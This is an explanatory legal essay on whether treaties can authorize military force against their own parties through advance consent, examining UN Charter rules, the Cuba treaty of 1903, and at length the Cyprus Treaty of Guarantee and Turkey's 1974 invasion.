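# Whether a Treaty Can Authorize Military Force Against Its Own Parties

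## Advance consent to force and the rules it meets

Some treaties allow their parties to use military force against another party that engages in conduct specified in the text. Each state consents to this when it joins, usually long before anyone has a reason to attack it. Lawyers disagree about whether this advance consent makes the later use of force lawful.

Suppose a treaty forbids its parties to build a certain kind of facility and lets the others bomb one if they find it. Ten years after ratifying the treaty, a state, perhaps under a different government, secretly builds one. The other parties find out and send aircraft to bomb it. The government objects that it does not consent to the strike, whatever its predecessors signed. The strike would almost certainly be illegal without the treaty, but the attacking states can reply that the state they are bombing gave its permission in writing.

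An *intervention clause* is a treaty provision in which parties agree in advance that force may be used on their territory. The *target state* is the party on whose territory the force would be used, and the *acting state* is the party or group of parties that would use it. Turkey relied on an intervention clause when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and members of the African Union and of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) have accepted others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a draft treaty that would let parties strike one another's AI facilities.

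### The ban and its two exceptions

The obstacle to the strike is Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the organization's 1945 founding treaty. The article forbids members to threaten or use force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Federica D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, notes that the ban is also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

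Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. This affects intervention clauses, which work mainly by deterring parties from breaking the treaty. When soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president in July 2023, ECOWAS warned that it might use force to restore him. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger*, published the following month, treated the warning alone as a possible violation of Article 2(4).

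The Charter also contains no exception allowing states to use force solely because another state has broken a treaty, however flagrantly. Article 2(3) obliges members to settle their disputes by peaceful means, and Article 33 lists such means, including negotiation, arbitration and judicial settlement.

Self-defence is one of two undisputed exceptions to the ban on force. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", and requires it to report to the Security Council at once. The existence of a forbidden building does not count as an armed attack. Customary law may extend the right to cover an imminent attack, though this is controversial. D'Alessandra gives the usual test, named after a nineteenth-century incident involving the ship *Caroline*, which requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of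 means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers read imminence in terms of time, so that the attack must be on its way. Others ask whether the defender has reached its last chance to prevent one. The United States and Israel seemed to argue the latter when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and experts were divided on whether the facts supported them. This is the closest existing law comes to a right to bomb a dangerous facility, and it still depends on an expected attack. A plant or laboratory that endangers its neighbours by accident, without hostile intent, fits badly under either reading.

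The other exception is authorization by the Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications. If it considers that these would be inadequate or have proved so, Article 42 allows it to take military action. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it to protect itself or a friendly state. For drafters of an arms control treaty, the veto is the main weakness of relying on the Council and the main reason to want a clause that works without it.

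The UN Charter is a kind of advance agreement to force. Under Articles 24 and 25, members let the Security Council act on their behalf and promise to carry out its decisions, including decisions to coerce one of them. Petra Perisic's *Intervention by Invitation* (2019) calls this an exceptional case of prior "blank authorization" and notes that the recipient is an international organization, not a state. The idea that a state may agree in advance to become a target is therefore old in UN law. It is contested whether states can give the same power to other states, or to a smaller group of them, without a Council vote.

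The ban on force is under heavy strain. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes three American operations as an escalating pattern: the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the raid on Caracas of 3 January 2026, and the campaign against Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. That is a critic's account, but D'Alessandra also examines each American justification for the Iran war, finds no evidence of an imminent attack, and writes that legal restraints appear to be eroding "at unprecedented pace". Even so, the United States claimed self-defence under Article 51 in a letter to the Security Council on 10 March. The ban currently does little to restrain strong states, but they still invoke its exceptions, and the legality of an intervention clause still depends on it.

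### Why a government may invite foreign troops

The UN Charter does not mention invitations to intervene, but the International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report on military assistance, calls it "uncontested" that consent can provide a valid legal basis for military operations across a border. The authority usually cited is the 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The Court observed that intervention is "allowable at the request of the government of a State", but refused to extend this to requests from an armed opposition because little would then remain of the rule against intervention. Anne Peters's *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent* lists recent operations conducted on the basis of government requests, including France's in Mali in 2013, at the request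 of the interim president, and the American-led coalition's in Iraq in 2014.

The rule exists because Article 2(4) protects a state against coercion, and a state that has asked for the troops is not being coerced. Lawyers attach conditions to this consent. In Perisic's account, it must come from someone entitled to speak for the state, be free of defects such as pressure, be express and clear, and come before the intervention. The Soviet Union failed the timing condition in Afghanistan in 1979. Its troops entered without the consent of the prime minister, who died in the operation, and the successor they installed then issued a request. That request could not make the intervention legal, even if the new government had been a genuine one.

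Troops who exceed the limits of a state's consent act illegally. In 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court described the Congo's consent to Ugandan troops as limited in time, place and objectives. In the bombing case, a clause allowing inspectors to seize equipment would therefore not cover an air strike on the building that houses it. The International Law Association committee points out that consent settles only whether a state may resort to force, so humanitarian law would still apply under a valid clause.

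### Present and advance consent

*Present consent*, which lawyers call ad hoc consent, is a state's agreement to a specific operation at the time it takes place. Nearly all the uncontroversial examples of consent to force are of this type. The government knows who is coming, why, and whom they will fight, usually someone other than the government, such as rebels or a terrorist group.

*Advance consent* is a state's agreement, usually in a treaty, to a future use of force on its territory if stated conditions arise. Just Security calls it an "anticipated invitation", which a state issues in the abstract and usually not close in time to the conflict. Syria gave such consent in 1998, when it authorized Turkey "to take all necessary security measures" up to five kilometres inside Syrian territory. Turkey cited that agreement in its legal case for its 2019 offensive in northern Syria.

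A state's advance consent by treaty and its present consent often coincide. If the target state's government welcomes the aircraft, its present consent is enough and the treaty adds little. The treaty clause is the only source of consent when the government objects or when there is no functioning government to ask. Most of the practice that lawyers cite in favour of consent is therefore weak evidence about the bombing case, because in that practice the target state had asked for help.

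### Defence pacts, basing agreements and referral clauses

An intervention clause is easy to confuse with more familiar provisions. A mutual defence pact, such as the one behind NATO, requires its parties to help one another against an armed attack. Its legal basis is collective self-defence under Article 51, and force is used to aid the state that was attacked. Allied aircraft may fly from a party's territory or fight above it, but that party is not their target.

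A basing agreement comes closer to advance consent to force, because the host agrees in advance to the presence of foreign forces on its soil, on certain terms. Perisic imagines a state A that lets state B station troops on its territory, and asks what follows if those troops stay too long or turn their weapons on A. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, using the troops contrary to the agreement, or extending their stay after it ends, is an act of aggression even if nobody fires a shot. The host has therefore consented to the troops' presence under the agreement, but not to an attack on itself.

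Other treaties commit the parties to report breaches to the Security Council but give no party a right to use force. The Council decides what to do, and any permanent member can block action. Article 35 of the Charter already lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Council, so the parties gain mainly a promise to use that route and an agreed definition of a breach. This arrangement avoids the legal difficulties of an intervention clause but does not allow as quick a response.

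Before the Charter, strong states commonly used intervention clauses in treaties with weak ones. The United States and Cuba signed such a treaty in Havana in May 1903. In Article III, as published by the U.S. State Department, Cuba "consents that the United States may exercise the right to intervene" to preserve Cuban independence and a government adequate to protect life, property and liberty. In Article VII, Cuba promised land for naval stations. Both articles copied the Platt Amendment, a 1901 American law that Cubans reluctantly wrote into their constitution while American troops occupied the island. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* lists interventions on these terms in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. In *Message to the Senate Requesting Approval of a Treaty with Cuba*, Roosevelt (1934) asked for consent to a new treaty that abolished the "contractual right to intervene", though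 the United States kept its lease on Guantánamo Bay. Because the clause ended by agreement, the episode does not show whether Cuba could have cancelled it alone.

### Four questions about the clause

Advance consent makes the strike in the bombing case lawful only if the acting state has a favourable answer to each of four questions. Otherwise, the state must rely on self-defence or Security Council authorization.

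The case for using force under a treaty depends first on whether advance consent counts as consent at all. The Institute of International Law, a body of senior scholars, adopted a resolution in Rhodes in 2011 that requires a state that has agreed by treaty to make a new request when force is to be used. Just Security replies that clauses like those in the African treaties would then have no legal significance, which is hard to reconcile with states' purpose in writing them.

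Most lawyers regard the ban on force as *jus cogens*, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. A treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void. An intervention clause can therefore be valid only if the ban never covered force used with consent, or if the part of the ban it conflicts with is not *jus cogens*.

The Charter may override a clause even if the clause is not void. Under Article 103, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Article 53 adds that regional bodies may take *enforcement action*, meaning coercive measures, only with the Council's authorization.

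The remaining issue is whether the target state can revoke its consent by objecting as the aircraft approach. In the Congo case the Court accepted that a state could withdraw its consent to foreign troops at any time. Just Security argues that this right overrides the ordinary law of treaties, under which a party cannot simply abandon a treaty it has signed. If that is correct, the government of a state that violates the treaty can end the permission to use force with a single objection, even just before the attack.

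## The 1960 Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee

Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in July 1974 is the best-known case since 1945 of a state using an intervention clause to justify force. Turkey relied on Article IV of the *Treaty of Guarantee*, which Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom signed in Nicosia on 16 August 1960, the day Cyprus became independent. The island's elected president had not invited Turkish troops, and his government's representative condemned them in the Security Council. Turkey therefore could not claim that Cyprus consented at the time, and its case depended on what Cyprus had agreed to in 1960.

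### From Zurich to Nicosia

Cyprus had been under British rule since 1878. Most Greek Cypriots, who made up about four-fifths of the population, wanted *enosis*, or union with Greece. Turkey and many Turkish Cypriots preferred to divide the island. Independence was a compromise that gave neither side what it wanted, and the guarantee was meant to stop either from undoing it.

Greece and Turkey settled the main terms and initialled a draft of the guarantee, without the Cypriots, at a summit in Zurich from 5 to 11 February 1959. A legal opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and written to oppose Cyprus's entry into the European Union, describes the Cypriots' part in what followed. Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot leader, heard about the Zurich terms within a day or so. He and Fazıl Küçük, the Turkish Cypriot leader, attended a conference in London that opened on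 17 February. On 19 February Makarios declared that he accepted the terms as the agreed foundation for a settlement, and he initialled the guarantee. A joint committee that included both communities then spent fifteen months drafting the final treaties and slightly changed the wording of the guarantee.

Greek Cypriots have since disputed how free this consent was. Spyros Kyprianou, as foreign minister, told the UN that the constitution had been "foisted on Cyprus" and that the 1960 agreements were unequal treaties and so void. According to the opinion Turkey published, nobody threatened Makarios personally or threatened the republic with force, and a weak bargaining position does not amount to coercion. That last point is the orthodox view in treaty law. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, concludes that the invasion was unlawful, but also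 observes that the Cypriot government never fully pursued its claim of invalidity. The government later invoked the same treaty against Turkey before the European Commission of Human Rights. It is hard to argue that Cyprus did not consent, even if it did so grudgingly.

### How Article IV works

The treaty protects a particular constitution as well as a country. In Article I, Cyprus promises to maintain its independence, territorial integrity and security, to respect its constitution, and to stay out of any political or economic union with another state. In Article II, the three guarantors guarantee the same things, including "the state of affairs established by the Basic Articles of its Constitution". The Basic Articles, which nobody could lawfully amend, divided power between the two communities, including by giving the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president separate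 vetoes over foreign policy. International law does not normally forbid a coup or a rewritten constitution, but in Cyprus either could break a treaty.

When the treaty is breached, Article IV requires Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom to consult about the "representations or measures" needed to secure compliance. If they cannot act together, each reserves "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the state of affairs the treaty created.

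Cyprus has no part in this procedure, although it is a party to the treaty and any action would take place on its soil. The duty to consult binds only the guarantors. The clause does not mention the Security Council, and it does not specify who decides whether a breach has occurred, when consultations must end, or how to determine whether they have failed. In practice each guarantor judges these matters for itself, and it may have its own reasons for finding a breach. It may even have committed the breach, since Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom also promise in Article II to prohibit, as far as it concerns them, activity aimed at union or partition.

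The clause's main safeguard is that a guarantor may act only to restore the arrangements the treaty established. It may not improve on the 1960 constitution, and a permanent division of the island would contradict the treaty.

### The meaning of "action"

Article IV does not mention armed force, and the parties have disagreed about its meaning from the start. Turkey reads "action" to include military action, while Greece and the Greek Cypriots read it as peaceful action only.

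The wording of Article IV alone does not settle whether "action" includes military force. In ordinary English, sending troops is a kind of action, and Article 42 of the UN Charter uses the word for operations by air, sea and land forces. The word "measures" is no clearer, because the Charter also uses it for steps short of force. Turkey's side can point to the shift within Article IV from "representations or measures", which the guarantors discuss together, to "action", which one of them may take alone. But the same paragraph also refers to "common or concerted action", and nothing there suggests that joint action would have to be military.

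The drafters could easily have written a plainer clause. Kareklas cites the 1954 agreement on the Suez Canal base, signed more than four years before the Zurich summit, which gave Britain a right to re-enter the area with military forces if certain states came under attack. That clause served the defence of the region and was not aimed at Egypt, so the comparison is relevant only to drafting habits. Still, it makes the omission of military force from the Cyprus treaty look deliberate.

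The negotiating record supports that impression. The delegations at Zurich kept no official minutes, and the fullest account comes from the historian Stephen Xydis, who interviewed Greek participants. According to Xydis, whom Kareklas quotes, Turkey submitted a draft that allowed a guarantor to act alone without first establishing whether joint action was possible. Turkey also asked for a specific reference to "military" action. The Greeks replied that the Charter prohibited military action, or at most allowed it under a Security Council decision. The delegations then adopted the present text, and the Turks continued to regard force as an available last resort, while the Greeks did not.

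This account comes from one side. If it is accurate, it gives each government some support. Turkey asked for an express military right and did not get one, but Greece knew what Turkey wanted and accepted a word broad enough to cover it. The two governments seem to have agreed on the text because each could read it differently. If so, they had no shared intention on force for later interpreters to find.

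The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules of treaty interpretation. It does not apply to earlier treaties, but lawyers generally accept that these rules reflect customary law. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and takes account of other rules of international law that bind the parties. The negotiating record can confirm a meaning or help when the text is ambiguous. Here the ordinary meaning is open and the record is divided, so the interpretation depends mostly on the other rules of international law.

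The Greek and Greek Cypriot case therefore rests mainly on *restrictive interpretation*. One version holds that a state's surrender of sovereignty must be read narrowly, so a treaty must expressly grant any right to invade. This version has weakened. In a 2009 judgment on navigation rights between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice agreed that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but refused to read treaty provisions narrowly for that reason alone.

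A better version of the argument starts from the presumption that states mean to act lawfully. Kareklas cites the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who held that states do not make treaties "in a legal vacuum", because other international rules already bind them. Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom were already UN members in 1960, bound by the prohibition of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and Cyprus joined within weeks of the treaty. If "action" can mean either lawful peaceful steps or an unlawful invasion, an interpreter should choose the lawful meaning unless the parties clearly intended the other.

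This argument assumes that force under a treaty would be unlawful, which is the point in dispute. If a state can validly agree in advance to force on its territory, both meanings of "action" are lawful and the presumption does not help to choose between them. The exchange at Zurich does help the Greek side. Greece had told Turkey that military action would violate the Charter, and Turkey then accepted a text without the word "military". A government that wants a right of doubtful legality, and knows that another party objects to it, has good reason to insist on clear language.

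Turkey's best reply is that the clause would have had little purpose if it excluded force. A guarantor hardly needed to reserve a right merely to protest and negotiate, which any state may do, and a guarantee that allowed nothing stronger would have done little to stop a coup. The second point is the stronger one, because Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots wanted a guarantee as the smaller community's only protection and would have seen little value in one that excluded force entirely. On the first point, a reserved right could still have a use without force, since it could excuse peaceful pressure that would otherwise be illegal, such as breaking a trade agreement or coercing another state over its constitution.

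Legal advice at the time contradicted the Turkish reading, though it came from lawyers working for Cyprus, one of the parties. On 25 January 1964 Elihu Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer, advised the Cypriot government that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. Criton Tornaritis, the republic's attorney-general, held that Article IV gave no such right whether or not the treaty was valid. Kareklas adds that the question should have gone to negotiation and then to a tribunal under a disputes clause. That clause belongs to the separate Treaty of Establishment and, as he quotes it, covers the interpretation of "the present Treaty", so it probably did not apply to Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee.

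The peaceful reading is better supported, mainly because Turkey asked for wording that expressly allowed force and accepted a text without it. But the text does not exclude force, and anyone convinced that advance consent to force is lawful could reasonably read the treaty as permitting it.

### The Security Council in 1964

The power-sharing system broke down a little over three years after independence. In 1963 Makarios proposed amending the constitution, including articles that could not lawfully be amended, and the Turkish Cypriots refused. Fighting between the communities followed in December, and Turkey threatened to intervene. Cyprus took the threat to the Security Council.

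The United Nations' *Examen des dispositions d'autres articles de la Charte*, a digest of how the Security Council has dealt with Charter articles, summarizes the debate. On 18 February 1964 the Cypriot representative said that preparations for an invasion had sped up after a conference in London failed. The Soviet representative replied the next day that Article 2(4) entitled Cyprus to the Council's protection.

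On 27 February, the British representative argued that the legality of force depended on its circumstances and objectives, and that the Charter itself accepted some uses of force, such as self-defence. He said the treaty's aims were consistent with Article 2(4). In his account, a guarantor could intervene only after a breach, meaning circumstances that threatened the republic's independence, territorial integrity or security, and only as far as necessary to restore the treaty's arrangements. He did not say outright that a guarantor could send troops, but his argument makes little sense unless some armed intervention was possible.

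Cyprus answered that the Charter allowed only two exceptions to its ban on force and that neither applied. Its representative said that members' obligations under Article 2(4) took priority over a treaty that supposedly authorized force if breached, and that the parties could not agree to make lawful an act the Charter prohibits. Lawyers would now make this argument through Article 103 and jus cogens.

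Cyprus changed its emphasis on 13 March, after Turkey sent the Secretary-General a letter that Cyprus treated as a threat and Turkish troopships and destroyers moved near the island. Its representative said that the treaty limited guarantors to representations or measures by peaceful means, and that Turkey's threat itself violated Article 2(4). This differs from the February claim, because if Article IV permits only peaceful steps, it does not conflict with the Charter, so none of it is invalid. Cyprus could make both claims in the alternative, as a lawyer would, but together they leave it unclear whether the government was rejecting the clause or only Turkey's reading of it.

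The Council avoided deciding whether the treaty could excuse the threat of force. Resolution 186, adopted unanimously on 4 March, quoted Article 2(4) of the Charter in full and called on all members to refrain from action or threats likely to worsen the situation in Cyprus. It took note of the parties' positions on the 1960 treaties without choosing between them, and recommended creating a UN peacekeeping force. Cyprus could welcome the quotation of Article 2(4), and Britain, which had defended the treaty a week earlier, could still vote for the text. A second resolution on 13 March repeated the call for restraint.

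### The landing of July 1974

On 15 July 1974 the military junta that ruled Greece organized a coup in Cyprus. President Makarios escaped, and the plotters replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a supporter of union with Greece. Greece had guaranteed the constitution that the coup overthrew, and few people disputed that this breached the treaty.

It is less clear whether Turkey met its duty to consult. Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit flew to London on 17 July to propose coordinated action under the treaty. Britain declined, and Turkish forces landed at dawn on 20 July. Kareklas argues that the consultation required by Article IV never took place, because it had to include Greece. James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, complained that Turkey had acted before Greece could be brought in. An American official, Joseph Sisco, had carried messages between Ankara and Athens, but Kareklas does not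 accept mediation as a substitute. Turkey could reply that there was little point in consulting the government responsible for the coup, and that joint action was impossible after Britain refused. But Article IV makes no exception for a guarantor at fault, and three days was very little time in which to conclude that consultation was hopeless.

In the Security Council on 20 July, Turkey's representative said that the treaty gave Turkey a right to take military action to restore constitutional government and protect the Turkish Cypriots. He also conveyed Ecevit's statement describing the landing as "an act to put an end to invasion", undertaken after all other means had failed. The Cypriot representative answered that the landing violated both the treaty and the Charter. He said that "action" meant peaceful measures and that, even if it included force, a guarantor could use force only to protect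 the constitution. Greece relied on the same reading of Article IV as it had at Zurich, but its standing to complain was poor because its officers had carried out a coup in Cyprus five days earlier.

Whether the July landing met the "sole aim" limit depends on what Turkey was trying to restore. Sampson resigned on 23 July, the junta in Athens fell at about the same time, and Glafkos Clerides, the president of the Cypriot parliament, became acting president as the constitution provided. Turkey had some claim to have brought about these changes. But Ecevit refused to say whether he meant to return Makarios to office, or whether Turkish troops would leave once they controlled the island. The Turkish embassy in London said the purpose was to protect the safety and property of the Turkish Cypriots and many Greek Cypriots. That may be a good reason to act, but Article IV does not list it as a permitted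 aim.

The constitution had also not worked as written since 1963, when the Turkish Cypriots' part in the government ended. Restoring the situation of 14 July 1974 would have returned Makarios to power without them, while restoring the 1960 arrangement would have brought them back into a government that Greek Cypriots considered unworkable. Turkey could argue that only the 1960 arrangement was "the state of affairs created by the present Treaty". On that view, restoring it was a lawful aim, but a landing could not achieve it without years of political work afterwards.

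On 20 July the Council adopted Resolution 353, which called on all states to respect Cyprus's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity, and demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention "in contravention of" that call. It also asked for the withdrawal of foreign troops who were present other than under international agreements, including those whose removal Makarios had requested, who were Greek officers. The resolution did not identify Turkey as the intervening state or mention Article IV. It named Turkey only when it called on the three guarantors to negotiate. It also expressed concern to restore the constitutional structure "established and guaranteed by international agreement". Kareklas reads the Council's resolutions as ample proof that the intervention was illegal, which is too strong for Resolution 353. Its wording also covered the Greek coup, and Turkey could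 claim that its own troops were there under an agreement. It is equally hard to read the resolution as approving the landing, because it demanded an immediate end to military intervention.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe was more favourable to Turkey. On 29 July, in Resolution 573, it described the landing as the exercise of a treaty right. The assembly consists of national parliamentarians and does not speak for governments, but its resolution is the clearest endorsement any international body gave to Turkey's use of the clause.

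### The August offensive

The guarantors met in Geneva from 25 July. A second round of talks, which included the two Cypriot communities, began on 8 August. Turkey demanded a separate Turkish Cypriot area covering about a third of the island, in one zone or several cantons. The talks failed early on 14 August, and Turkish forces attacked again within hours. By the ceasefire of 16 August they held more than a third of Cyprus.

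This offensive is much harder to defend under Article IV. Sampson had gone and a constitutional successor was in office, so the breach that had justified the July landing was over, at least in its most obvious form. According to Kareklas, Turkey had also received assurances at Geneva about constitutional government and the safety of Turkish Cypriots. Turkey could still argue that the 1960 power-sharing had not returned and that Turkish Cypriots outside its lines were in danger. But at Geneva it demanded a new territorial arrangement that was not in the 1960 constitution, and a guarantor that fights for a different constitution is not acting with the sole aim of restoring the old one.

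The results support the same conclusion. Turkish forces stayed, most Greek Cypriots fled or were driven from the north, and the Turkish Cypriot leadership declared a federated state there in 1975 and an independent one in 1983, which only Turkey recognizes. In Article II, Turkey had promised to prohibit activity aimed at partition. Kareklas treats these events as evidence that restoration was never Turkey's real purpose, even in July. That inference is plausible but not certain, since a government's aims can grow with its success. The August offensive fails the test even without that inference.

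International reaction changed after the second attack. On 16 August 1974, in Resolution 360, the Security Council recorded its formal disapproval of the "unilateral military actions" against Cyprus, and in December it endorsed a General Assembly resolution that urged the speedy withdrawal of all foreign forces. The Council of Europe's members no longer maintained the position of their parliamentary assembly. A British parliamentary text of the 1986–87 session, which Kareklas quotes, describes the extension of the Turkish occupation in August 1974 and afterwards as illegal under both the 1960 treaties and the Charter. It does not condemn the landing of 20 July in the same terms.

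### What other states rejected

A state that condemned Turkey might have thought that Article IV was invalid, that it did not cover force, or that Turkey had misused it. The first view would cast doubt on every intervention clause in other treaties, while the last would affect only clauses used in bad faith.

Cyprus is the only party that clearly argued that the clause was invalid, and it did not do so consistently. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia came close to that position in 1964 when they defended Cyprus by appeal to Article 2(4), but the digest's summary of their arguments does not include a claim that the clause was void. Greece objected at Zurich to reading the clause as permitting military force and has maintained that objection.

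British officials and politicians were mostly willing to accept that the clause allowed force. Asked by a parliamentary committee whether Britain had a right to use force in 1974, Callaghan said, "I dare say legally we had", but he doubted that doing so would have been wise. The committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had a legal right, a moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene, and had failed to act for reasons that the government would not give. Lord Caradon, who as Hugh Foot had signed the treaty for Britain, told the House of Lords in 1983 that he had watched events with "dismay and shame" because Britain had not carried out its undertaking. These statements were not formal government positions, and Kareklas notes that the United Kingdom took no official line in 1974 on the content of Article IV's second paragraph. They do show that the Turkish reading was not eccentric,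 since officials and politicians from a guarantor with no claim to the island also found it natural.

The Security Council and Britain have since treated the treaty as still in force. When the Turkish Cypriots declared independence in 1983, the Council called the declaration incompatible with the Treaty of Guarantee. In 1992 it endorsed proposals by the Secretary-General that would have kept the treaty in force. A British minister told Parliament in 1987 that the treaty still applied. Britain has a particular interest in the treaty because the 1960 agreements also secure its military bases on the island. A House of Commons committee warned that the agreements might all collapse if Britain abandoned one part of them.

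The legal opinion published by Turkey cites much of this practice to show that the treaty is valid. The practice supports that conclusion but does not prove that Article IV permits force. The Council has relied on the promises in Articles I and II, which prohibit partition, and those promises could survive without the right of action in Article IV. The opinion itself suggests that Article IV could be severed from the rest of the treaty. States have also applied the treaty selectively. The opinion argued that Cyprus's membership of the European Union was a forbidden union with other states and that Greece and Britain were bound to veto it, but neither did, and Cyprus joined in 2004.

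The case therefore gives limited support to each side of the wider argument. No court or UN body held the clause void in the years when it was most in dispute, and its supporters can fairly cite that. But this silence is weak evidence of acceptance, particularly in the Council, whose members had political reasons to avoid offending Turkey, Greece or Britain. The Council also never upheld the clause as a basis for force. It could easily have done so in July 1974, when the breach was plain and the guarantor's cause had some sympathy, but it demanded an end to foreign intervention instead. The evidence best supports the view that most states rejected Turkey's use of the clause from August 1974 onwards and left undecided whether it was valid and whether it permitted force.

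### The guarantee in the peace talks

The right to act alone has become one of the main obstacles to reunifying the island. Greece and the Greek Cypriots want to abolish the guarantee and have Turkish troops withdraw. Turkey has defended the guarantee as protection for the Turkish Cypriots, who fear a return to the violence of the 1960s. UN-sponsored talks at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, came close to a settlement in July 2017 but collapsed. The guarantee and the Turkish troops were among the main disagreements, and Secretary-General António Guterres had reportedly proposed ending the unilateral right of intervention.

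Guterres brought the two Cypriot leaders and the three guarantors together again for informal meetings in Geneva in March 2025 and in New York that July. They agreed on practical steps such as opening new crossing points but did not reopen formal negotiations. In October, Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman as their leader. He supports a federal settlement, while his predecessor, Ersin Tatar, had insisted on two sovereign states. Erhürman's election improved the prospects for talks, but at the end of 2025 the guarantors still held the rights they had reserved in 1960.

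## Whether consent given in advance counts as consent

A government's present consent makes a foreign military operation on its territory lawful, as long as the troops stay within the limits it sets. Lawyers agree on this rule but disagree about why it holds, and the reason affects whether a treaty signed ten years earlier can have the same effect.

### Two accounts of why consent works

On the *exclusion account*, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans force by one state against another, never covered force that the territorial state agrees to. Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer, sets out the reasoning in *Intervention by Invitation: The Expanding Role of the UN Security Council*. An operation the state has accepted infringes neither its independence nor its sovereignty, so the acting state has nothing to justify or excuse. Svenja Raube's *Anticipatory consent to military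 intervention* (2023), a study of treaties that contain invitations to intervene, describes this as the predominant view, although its supporters give different reasons for it.

On the *justification account*, foreign troops who use force in another state with its consent do what the ban forbids, but the consent gives them a defence. Federica Paddeu argues for this view in *Military assistance on request and general reasons against force* (2020). Surgery on a consenting patient can similarly be seen either as no assault at all or as a wounding that the patient's consent justifies.

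The two accounts give the same answer in everyday cases, but they differ on the burden of proof. If consent takes force outside the ban, a complaining state would have to show that the force was used against it, meaning without its agreement. If consent is a defence, the acting state would have to prove that the agreement existed and covered what its troops did.

The accounts of consent also differ in how well they fit with jus cogens, the peremptory norms of international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, lists consent as one of several defences in Article 20 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 26, none of those defences can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. If the ban on force is peremptory, the justification account, which treats consent as a defence, seems to imply that even present consent cannot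 make force lawful, and hardly anyone accepts that. Hafner (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, raised this objection in a report for the Institute of International Law, and his colleagues on the subject agreed that consent should not count as a defence to the use of force. Supporters of the justification account can point to the Commission's commentary on Article 26, which accepts that a state's consent may matter in applying some peremptory norms and gives a foreign military presence as an example. Whether states can waive the ban at all is a separate question.

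### What the accounts imply for an old clause

Under the exclusion account, the legality of the strike in the bombing case depends on whether it is force against the target state. The government says it is. The other parties can answer that Article 2(4) protects states, not governments, and that this state expressed its will in a treaty that is still in force. This is a serious answer, because international law attributes treaties to the state and not to the cabinet that signed them. But the exclusion account is persuasive because a state that has asked for foreign troops is cooperating with them. A state whose government is ordering its air defences to fire is not cooperating in any ordinary sense, so the acting state has to rely on a purely legal form of agreement. The majority view is therefore harder to extend to an old clause than it first seems.

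The justification account fits an old clause more easily. A defence can rest on consent the state gave earlier, provided that the consent remains valid and covers the operation. The acting state can admit that it used force against an unwilling government and then cite the treaty as its defence. But jus cogens threatens this account more than any other, because Article 26 allows no defence for breaching a jus cogens norm.

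### The argument for the clause

The case for advance consent has four premises:

1. A state may consent to foreign force on its territory.
2. It may give that consent before the force is used.
3. A treaty is a valid and clear way to give it.
4. The consent remains effective even if the government refuses when the time comes.

If all four are true, the strike is lawful as far as consent is concerned. The first three are fairly secure.

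Almost nobody disputes the first premise, but some lawyers limit it. Corten argues that consent does not make an intervention lawful if its object and effects deny a people the right to choose its own political system. He reads the word "allowable" in the Nicaragua judgment as leaving room for such limits. Hafner adds that self-determination belongs to the people, so a government cannot give it up. These limits matter more for a clause that protects a constitution, like the one in Cyprus, than for a clause that forbids a type of facility.

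Article 20 supports the second premise. It provides that a state's valid consent to "a given act" by another state removes the act's wrongfulness toward the consenting state, to the extent that the act stays within the limits of the consent. The Commission's commentary accepts that a state may consent in advance or while the act is taking place. Approval given afterwards can at most waive a claim over an act that was wrongful when it happened. Hafner recalls the commentary's example, the referendum that Germany held in Austria in April 1938, a month after annexing the country. The Nuremberg tribunal refused to accept that vote as Austrian consent to the annexation.

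The article does not settle how far in advance a state may consent, or in how much detail. The phrase "a given act" most naturally refers to an identified operation, such as a flight across the state's airspace next week. An intervention clause describes a category of acts, which may include operations nobody imagined at signature. The commentary also requires the state to have actually expressed its consent, so presuming that it would have agreed if asked is not enough. A detailed clause can meet that requirement, but a vague one makes it easier for the acting state to presume consent that was never expressed.

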